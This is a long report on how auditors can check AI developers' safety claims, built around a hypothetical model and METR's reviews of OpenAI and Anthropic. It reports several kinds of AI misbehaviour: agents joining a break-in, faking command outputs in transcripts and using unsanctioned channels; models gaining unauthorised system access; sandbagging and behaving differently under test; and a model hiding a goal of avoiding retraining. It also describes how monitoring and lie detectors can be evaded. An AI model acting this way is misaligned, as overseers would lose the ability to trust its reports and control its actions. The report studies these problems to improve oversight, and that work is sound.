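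Some records will still be lost for good. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that auditors judge a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and name the missing record when it is undecidable. Suppose 95 of Heron's 10,000 transcripts never turn up. One authentic transcript of Heron denying that it deleted a file would still contradict a claim that it never does so. But a claim that it does so in fewer than 0.5 percent of runs would be undecidable, because the missing runs alone make up nearly 1 percent of the total.

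### The best of several runs

A complete and genuine transcript can still come from a lucky run. Suppose Heron has a 12 percent chance of completing each of the 100 hacking tasks, and the limit is fewer than 10 completed tasks. Heron's average score is 12, but it will score below 10 in about 23 percent of runs. If staff run the test five times and report the lowest score, they will have a passing result about 72 percent of the time. They may do this without intending to cheat, because they look for bugs in the test only after a high score, then fix what they find and run it again.

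Extra runs help the developer less if their results are similar. If Heron completes the same tasks every time, its developer gains nothing by choosing the best of five runs. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for leaderboards, public rankings where a company can test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found as many as 27 private versions from Meta on one leaderboard in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

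In Yang and Chen's examples, choosing the best of 27 related versions calls for the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Outsiders cannot make this correction because only the company knows how many versions there were and how similar they were. Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims on another leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden versions.

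Unlike the public, an auditor can ask how many times the developer ran the test and compare the answer with the computing log. The stronger remedy is to agree on the test plan before anyone sees a result. Zhao would have the auditor and developer fix the rule the claim refers to, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that will settle it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. For Heron, the plan would name the model version, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and runs, the treatment of crashes, and the limit of 10. The auditor then takes a fingerprint of the plan and test files and gives a copy of the fingerprint to a third party.

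Staff can still fix a bug and rerun the test, but the report then has to show both scores and the reason for the second run. Dai and colleagues followed a similar rule in their own research. They registered 59 predictions for their later experiments, and readers can see that 14 failed.

### Repeating reported results

AS 1105 uses the term "reperformance" when an auditor independently repeats a company's procedure. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 test results and 5 percent are wrong. If the auditor picks 60 at random and repeats them, the auditor has a little over a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one wrong result, and will expose three on average.

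Repeating a random sample of results is much less likely to catch rare errors. If only five of the 1,000 results are wrong, repeating 60 has about a 27 percent chance of exposing at least one. The auditor should therefore also repeat the few results on which the release decision depends.

Tracing each reported number back to the run that produced it takes fewer resources than repeating the run. *RECLAIM* (2026) used an AI auditor to do this when grading AI agents that were trying to reproduce the findings of machine-learning papers. The researchers froze the grading rules first, and the auditor treated every agent's report as a set of unverified claims. An agent that copied a number from the paper instead of measuring it scored zero. The auditor's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of people grading the same runs. But the auditor did not rerun any experiments, so it could not catch errors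 that left no trace in the records.

A language model generates its words partly at random, and small differences between computers can also change them, so an auditor who repeats a developer's test will seldom get the same text word for word, even if the developer reported it honestly. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error. For single answers, *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to check whether an output came from the claimed model despite this variation.

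### Tests that are too weak

Repeating a weak test under the same settings repeats its flaws. Charnock and colleagues describe how limited access causes evaluators to miss dangerous abilities, for instance when a cap on queries leaves too few results for a firm conclusion. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix problems with those tests and run them again. More time can also help correct a hasty evaluator's overestimate of the danger.

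The auditor can check for weak elicitation by increasing the effort step by step. Heron's score rose from 6 to 30 with ten attempts and a code editor. If the score reaches 31 with twenty attempts, more attempts are probably not worthwhile. If it reaches 41, the test has not yet reached the model's limit, and the auditor should state this in the report. Even a score that has levelled off is only a minimum, because a more skilful tester or a better tool might raise it.

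Many auditors now use AI models for part of their testing, which gives the developer another way to influence the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an automated auditor elicits from a model can depend on the context the auditor receives. In one set-up, the automated auditor could read transcripts of the target model's earlier work on a benchmark. If Heron's developer chooses such background material, the developer influences the test even though every question comes from the auditor's own software.

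### Questions the model has already seen

New tasks can reveal whether a developer's test set was in the model's training data. In the invented 49-day audit, Heron did about equally well on the developer's 100 tasks and the auditor's 40 new ones, so the developer's tasks look fair. If Heron had completed only 5 of the 100 but 12 of the 40, the auditor would have had reason to suspect that training had taught it to refuse or fail the developer's tasks.

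However, the new tasks might be easier. To find out, the auditor can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote either set. If the older model does equally well on both, a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain Heron's results.

Access to test data can help a developer raise its model's scores even if the model hasn't memorised any answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that access to data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public compare models, significantly improved the performance of developers' models. Heron's auditor should therefore hold back some of its tasks for later versions of the model. It should also assume that a task is no longer useful once it has run on a system where the developer can store it, unless the contract forbids storing it and someone can check that the developer has complied.

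### Whether it is the same model

Engineers may change a model after the tests, for example by compressing it to reduce running costs or by replacing its filters a week before release. A fingerprint of the weights, taken before the audit and again at release, shows whether the files are identical. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend this check because it stops anyone from substituting a simpler or sanitised model. The auditor should also fingerprint the standing instructions, filters and tools, since Heron's behaviour depends on them too. Saving the same weights in another format changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but the auditor should ask for an explanation and perhaps repeat a few tests.

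Even when the files match, a customer cannot tell from them which model is answering over the internet. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit of services offering Meta's Llama models, which found that a third deviated from the reference weights. An outsider can look for such deviations by comparing many of a service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. The paper's own method uses one-word answers, because models have characteristic favourites when asked to name a random number or call a coin toss.

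Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, instead compare which tools a model chooses to use. Their method caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models, but when providers added hidden instructions, it wrongly flagged 7 percent of the honest ones. An alarm from such a test therefore justifies demanding the fingerprint but not accusing the provider. The number of answers also matters, because no single response can reveal that a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model (*API-TAIL*, 2026).

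Before release, nobody outside the company has a copy of Heron to compare with. The auditor should save several thousand of its answers during the audit, then put the same questions to the version customers get and compare the answers.

### A model that behaves differently when tested

AS 1105 warns that people may work differently when they are observed. Similarly, a language model that detects a test may sandbag. It may also follow rules during the test and break them at other times, even if nobody at the company trained it to do so. The other checks in this section could all succeed without addressing this problem.

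Records of ordinary use offer the best comparison. Suppose Heron deletes files without permission in 2 of 1,000 test runs. The auditor draws 1,000 runs at random from the logs of the company's own staff and finds 15 such deletions. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the staff may have given Heron riskier work. To check, the auditor can run some of the staff's tasks in the test environment, copied as exactly as possible. If the deletions disappear, Heron is probably reacting to the test itself.

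This comparison cannot test for behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Company staff do not ask Heron to attack a hospital, so the auditor cannot tell from their logs whether it would hide its ability to do so. The auditor has to rely instead on realistic tests, the model's written reasoning and perhaps its internal activity, none of which is reliable enough to settle the question.

### How much access the checks need

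Deliberate manipulation of evidence can defeat checks that look only at a model's outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when an auditor needs to see more than the outputs and when more queries or computing would be enough.

The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries or transcripts it could use, and its access to the model. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. At the next level, it also saw the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer. At the highest level, it also saw the model's hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between question and answer. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

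| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to find out | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Is the answer the developer reports the model's real answer to the query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers | 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
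| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

On fairness, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap between groups runs from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate them.

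The manipulation task gave the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of manipulated answers from honest ones). With access to the answers alone, the probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

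For lies, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on the same scale, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. These figures varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a level of access that is adequate for one model may be too low for another.

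The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie some probes did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had become fitted to details specific to one kind of lie. An auditor who brings a lie detector to Heron should therefore first test it on several kinds of lies that were not in its training data.

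The study has other limits. Its first two tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and its language-model task used a benchmark instead of real use. The researchers trained the probes with the right answers, which a real auditor usually does not have. Their contour charts show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, which makes the results look better in the way Yang and Chen describe, although Goyal and colleagues disclose this and also plot averages. A better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

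Auditors can still use these results when negotiating access. If Heron's developer refuses to show its internals but offers ten times as many queries, the auditor could accept if its question is about fairness, but should refuse if it needs to know whether the reported answers are real. To help the auditor detect lies, the developer could share the activity of one layer near the output, which would provide most of the benefit, at least for familiar kinds of lies, without handing over the weights.

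### What proofs and secure hardware can show

A file fingerprint shows that a file has not changed, but not that anyone used it to produce a given result. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the company first commits to a fixed set of weights and then attaches a short proof to each result. Anyone can check within seconds that the committed model produced that output from that input. A related proof shows that a committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs that an auditor chose.

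Making the proof takes the most computing, but the amount needed is falling fast. In 2025, *DiFR* repeated an estimate that proving a single answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days of computing. Xia and colleagues now list a commercial system, Attestable, that reaches 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model on one high-end chip. At that speed, an audit with 100 tasks, ten attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt would take about 11 days on one chip, or 13 hours on twenty. Heron would probably be much larger and need more computing.

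Secure hardware is the main alternative. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a processor that encrypts the memory it uses, blocks the machine's operator from accessing it, and signs a statement of which software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) builds an audit procedure on such hardware. The developer loads an encrypted model, the auditor loads an encrypted test, and neither can read the other's file. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

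The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model at about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Newer hardware has removed much of that slowdown and extra cost. The Nvidia system protects models that run across several chips, and *πCreds* (2026) reports that many language-model workloads slow down only slightly in secure mode.

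Trust is now the bigger problem. Users have to trust the chip maker, and in 2025 researchers showed that a device fitted between a computer and its memory could extract secrets from protected processors. According to *πCreds*, signed statements become worthless once an attacker obtains the signing keys this way. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre offers good protection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that users also have to trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware. In an AI audit, however, the developer may own the data centre, and would then be guarding the machine that is supposed to check its work. A machine at a site that neither side controls would be better, if the developer agrees to send the encrypted weights there.

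*Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services that most companies use, those of Amazon, Google and OpenAI, and found that none offered even a cryptographically signed score.

A signed score or a proof could establish that a particular version of Heron completed 6 of 100 particular tasks. The hospital still would not know whether the tasks were hard enough, whether Heron had seen them in training, whether it would behave the same way at work, or whether four earlier runs had produced higher scores. Schnabl and colleagues publish each signed result in a public log, which would expose repeated runs on the secure machine. To prevent the developer from rehearsing elsewhere, the auditor would also have to keep the tasks secret until the test begins.

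## What outside reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic could establish

Unlike Heron's auditor, who can plan every check in advance, real reviewers have had to work with whatever access a developer offered. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed models and safety claims from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It takes no payment from developers for these assessments, and according to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. What METR could see, ask and publish therefore matters more than payment when judging its reviews.

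### From running tests to asking the developer

METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's GPT-5 combined METR's own tests with management assertions, which were OpenAI's assurances about matters METR could not inspect. Some questions about a model are hard to answer without such assurances. That summer, METR (2025) reported that simple monitoring of models' written reasoning could catch them cheating in its tests. This method fails if a developer has trained its model to keep thoughts of cheating out of the written reasoning, and an outsider who sees only the finished model has to ask the developer whether it did so.

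A year later, METR's own tests had become a smaller part of the evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved, so the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly on trend.

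Three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information and its own knowledge of earlier models to review Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of remote access, but these were probably too few to catch an occasional misleading score among the 212.

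METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The same terms applied to Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) called a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", a name that suggests the model was unfinished.

METR needs harder tasks so that it can depend less on the developer, but tasks that take a model weeks are expensive to build. Ten days of access would be too short to run many of them.

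### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic also argues in published reports that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. One section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might act against its developer's intentions and cause great harm. The section's argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

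In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

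The reviewers could agree with a developer's conclusion and still criticise the evidence for it, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Heron's developer estimates a 2 percent chance that Heron could do catastrophic harm unnoticed, a 5 percent chance that it would try if it could, and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.02 percent. A reviewer accepts the first figure but thinks the evidence for the other two is poor, and uses 50 and 60 percent instead. The risk is then 0.6 percent, which is thirty times higher but still below 1 percent.

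The disagreement becomes serious if the next model is more capable. If the first figure rises from 2 to 80 percent, the developer's estimate becomes 0.8 percent and the reviewer's becomes 24 percent. A buyer who read only that METR "agreed risk was low" would miss this. The agreement applied to the models Anthropic had in July and gives little reason to expect the same conclusion about their successors.

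Even the judgement about capabilities is less secure than it sounds, because METR had not found Mythos 5's limit when it tested the model in June. The October review added no tests. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

That internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was probably the review's most valuable result, because nobody could have reached it from the public report. But readers cannot see the examples, so they have to trust the reviewers' judgment.

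A reviewer learns more by attacking a monitoring system than by reading about it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise that it ran at OpenAI with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses but could not establish how often a misbehaving model would find them.

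Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. The veto power still matters to anyone who reads several of these reviews, because they might never learn of one that was vetoed.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May on an earlier report, which claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of how its models were used had too small a sample and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Auditors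 can't rely on the second reason before deployment, because a lack of public reports is evidence only after the public has used the model.

The May review had some effect. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. This let readers see what Anthropic changed after criticism, which a single final version would not have shown.

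### More access and less to read

METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, and saw much more this time. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

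"Less than 2" accurately describes 1.97, but most readers would imagine a wider margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The review was part of a larger assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

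On Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. An outsider who saw only the 1.9 figure could not have judged how much it depended on these choices.

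METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair, because other developers could use evidence about what speeds up AI research to speed up their own.

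METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they should be able to, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Readers who see only the verdict can't tell whether the reviewer was competent or too friendly. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible. The November assessment shows how far a review can fall short of openness even when the reviewer supports it.

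### Six days at OpenAI

Cotra also investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, together with Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues call this the only outside investigation of the incident. According to their summary of its terms, the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public.

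For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. Greenblatt says the agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded three questions that a customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's security would want answered: how well its safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

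Almost all the data also came from a single week, 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and that the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July. The team could therefore describe that week in detail but not say whether it was typical.

Within those limits, the transcripts supported firm findings about what agents did and what reasons they gave. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how their task was scored. But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. An investigator could test this by changing one thing, such as telling the model that the scoring was different, and seeing whether it still misbehaved. The team could not do this with the main model, which accounted for roughly 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI said it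 had withdrawn the model from its own researchers as well, so the restriction was not aimed only at outsiders, but it still limited what the team could conclude.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. More than 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the total, contained false records of what a command had returned. The team saw only fakes that were easy to notice, so it may have missed subtler ones. The investigators also had to read the transcripts with help from OpenAI's models, including one that had played a minor part in the incident. Their report describes a case where a model's summary made an agent's deceptive conduct sound more innocent than it was.

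Redaction seems to have done little harm in this case. In the opening statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI had limited the inquiry mainly by restricting its scope before the work began. The November review at Anthropic had a much wider scope and was restricted mainly at publication. Comparing the number of redactions would therefore give the wrong impression of which reviewers saw more.

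According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a thorough inquiry into such an incident should examine what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and working conditions had produced them. The August team could begin to answer the first question, but its agreement did not cover the second.

A reviewer's request can also lead a developer to evidence it had overlooked. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set the scan had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

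Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, which no sample of the original 141,000 transcripts could have revealed. OpenAI's investigators also had gaps in their dataset. They had planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to make up for those gaps.

### Counting incidents

METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. The main danger it considered was a "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside the company's control. METR supplemented the companies' information with public evidence and its own tests. The tests included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure (METR, 2026).

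The report documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major developers. METR plotted incidents by how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly exceeded what its user intended. This is good evidence that such behaviour happens at more than one company, and because four developers took part, it was harder for any one of them to dismiss the problem as a rival's. However, calculating how often the behaviour occurs would also require the number of runs from which the incidents were drawn.

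The UK AI Security Institute could calculate how often Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations because it ran the test itself. It gave the model a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If those runs were typical of the challenge, the true rate was probably between 11 and 35 percent.

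Anthropic supplied the model, but the institute produced its own record of what the model did. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic followed in October with its own analysis of the transcripts. The company was therefore studying an outsider's evidence, the reverse of most METR reviews, which made the main finding very hard for it to dispute. However, the test covered unusual conditions, and the result does not apply to a hospital using a released model with its safeguards on.

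### Whether testing the final version is enough

Most pre-release reviews examine a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that such tests may miss scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not want and hides its intentions or abilities.

A scheming model would escape detection in its final form only if it behaved well whenever it might be caught and its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Apollo thinks such a model would probably have been easier to catch at an earlier stage, before it learned to hide, but is "very uncertain" about this.

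Suppose that halfway through training, Heron writes in its reasoning that it should pass a safety test to avoid being retrained. Alarmed staff add training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and the remark never appears again. Heron may have lost the goal of avoiding retraining, or it may have learned not to mention it. The final version could pass safety tests in either case. An auditor who knew what the staff saw and how they responded would at least know to look harder for signs of that goal.

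Apollo proposes three ways for outsiders to get this information:

- test versions of the model saved during training
- inspect the training data and the tasks the model learned from
- review a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response

The work could happen during training, so it need not delay a release. Reading the log would also expose fewer trade secrets than inspecting the data.

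The best argument against auditing earlier versions of a model is that people use the final version, and nobody knows how to interpret the earlier ones. Developers correct faults throughout training, and a model that schemed halfway through might be harmless by the end. Apollo concedes much of this. It wrote in July that nobody had yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice, so it was unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. Nobody knows how much corrective training is too much, either. A developer could reasonably say that a small team of auditors should spend its time on harder tests of the model the company will sell.

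This reply is a good reason to keep testing the final version and to treat inspecting training data as research for now. It doesn't justify relying on the final tests alone, because they can't distinguish a corrected Heron from one that has learned not to show the problem. Logging the developer's interventions seems easy enough to require now.

The reply also fails for the simpler reason that a model can do damage before its public release, as METR argued in January 2025. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal.

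UK AISI suggests a compromise that needs no access to training data. Evaluators would test at intervals over a model's life, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer adds new tools after release, or when outside research makes it easier to draw out hidden abilities. Testing before internal use would fit the same schedule, and it is the addition that the incidents of 2026 most clearly support.

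### The reviews compared

METR carried out all of these reviews except the UK institute's test, and worked with Redwood Research on the OpenAI inquiry.

| Review | Claim or question | What the developer supplied | What the reviewer checked for itself | What stayed out of reach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Is the model dangerous? | Model access and assurances | Ran its own tests | The facts behind the assurances | Depended partly on OpenAI's word |
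| Anthropic's February report, automated research, May 2026 | Catastrophic risk is very low | The report and some private material | Compared it with its own evaluations and public evidence | Some private material, for the public | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could agents inside four companies escape control? | Information from all four | Ran its own tests and used public evidence | No important redactions beyond those noted | Documented dozens of incidents |
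| UK institute's test of Mythos 5, August 2026 | How well can the model hack? | The model | Ran 43 tests and kept the records | How the model behaves in ordinary use | Unsanctioned actions in nine runs |
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Seven questions on behaviour, reasoning and collaboration | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with staff | Analysed the transcripts | The main model, the safeguards, most activity outside one week | Described what agents did and the reasons they gave |
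| Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 | How well can the model do AI research? | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten days' access | Ran a few tests | Most of the company's internal records | A preliminary assessment, mainly from Anthropic's information |
| Anthropic's August report, misalignment, October 2026 | Catastrophic risk is low | The internal version of the report | Checked the reasoning but ran no new tests | The private examples, for the public | Best guess agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited |
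| Anthropic's rate of progress, November 2026 | How fast are its models improving? | Eleven weeks' access, internal data, about fifteen interviews | Analysed the data in several ways | Most of the key evidence, for the public | About twice as fast as before, with high uncertainty |

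## Judging how much assurance an audit report gives

A hospital that reads an audit of Heron has to decide how much the report should raise its confidence. A sceptic would say not at all. On this view, a report gives assurance only if it would probably have read differently had the claim been false. A developer that controls the evidence would hand over only what supported the claim, so the report would read the same either way. The sceptic would conclude that an audit on developer-controlled data gives no independent assurance, however honest the auditor. The sceptic's best example is PwC's opinions on Facebook, which stayed clean throughout the Cambridge Analytica affair.

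### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that before reading anything, the hospital thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Heron has a serious flaw. Suppose also that the auditor never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 100 would have the flaw and 900 would not.

In a group of 1,000 models, 100 of them flawed, an audit that detects 90 percent of flaws passes 10 flawed models and all 900 sound ones. Ten of its 910 clean reports are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. An audit that detects only 20 percent of flaws passes 80 flawed models, so 80 of its 980 clean reports, or about 8.2 percent, are wrong. If the audit detects nothing, the chance stays at 10 percent and a clean report gives no assurance.

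If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the audit and *c* is the share of flaws the audit catches, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

A clean audit report gives a little assurance even if the audit catches only 20 percent of flaws. The higher the catch rate, the more assurance the report gives. Audit reports seldom state this rate, so the reader has to estimate it.

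The assurance also depends on how likely the reader thought a flaw was before the audit. Someone who starts with an even chance that Heron is flawed should still see about a 9 percent chance of a flaw after a clean report from the better audit. False alarms matter much less to a clean report. If the better audit also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound models, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would rise from 1.1 to 1.2 percent. A bad report would be less reliable, though, because a third of the flagged models would be sound.

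A second audit helps only if it can find something the first one missed. If an AI system has a 10 percent chance of having a flaw, and an audit has a 20 percent chance of catching it, one clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw to 8.2 percent. A second clean audit using separate evidence lowers it to 6.6 percent. If both auditors read the same forty transcripts chosen by the developer's staff, it probably stays near 8.2 percent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This is good advice, but it helps most when each organisation collects its own evidence.

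### Four replies to the sceptic

An auditor's checks can expose a developer's false claims in the audit report. If the auditor compares the transcripts with an outside log, chooses the sample and sets new tasks, the developer no longer decides what the auditor finds. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including comparisons of the company's public and private documents, protected channels for whistleblowers, and bounties for their disclosures. Whistleblowers are especially useful because they supply evidence that the company did not select.

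Checks work well on questions that complete records can settle, such as whether Heron scored 6. They work less well if a deceptive model recognises the test and, as Apollo Research (2026) warns, appears benign. An auditor with every transcript could not then tell it from a safe model, so the sceptic is right about that case even if the developer has hidden nothing.

Another reply is that false statements carry liability. Heron's maker risks a fine of up to $600 million if it misleads the European Commission after a formal request, but only about $1 million per violation if it misleads a private auditor in California. Either penalty affects only developers that know about the flaw. Suppose that, of 100 developers with a flawed model, 60 don't know about the flaw. If the threat of a fine leads 30 of the other 40 to disclose it, the catch rate is 30 percent and a clean report still leaves a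 7.2 percent chance of a flaw. Liability also does little to stop a developer from selecting favorable evidence, since forty genuine transcripts may contain no false statement. It is most useful when the auditor has asked a direct question and received a written answer.

Auditors can face liability too. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved once lead auditors had to sign their findings. But they worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, will refuse to audit the riskiest models if a lawsuit could ruin them. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

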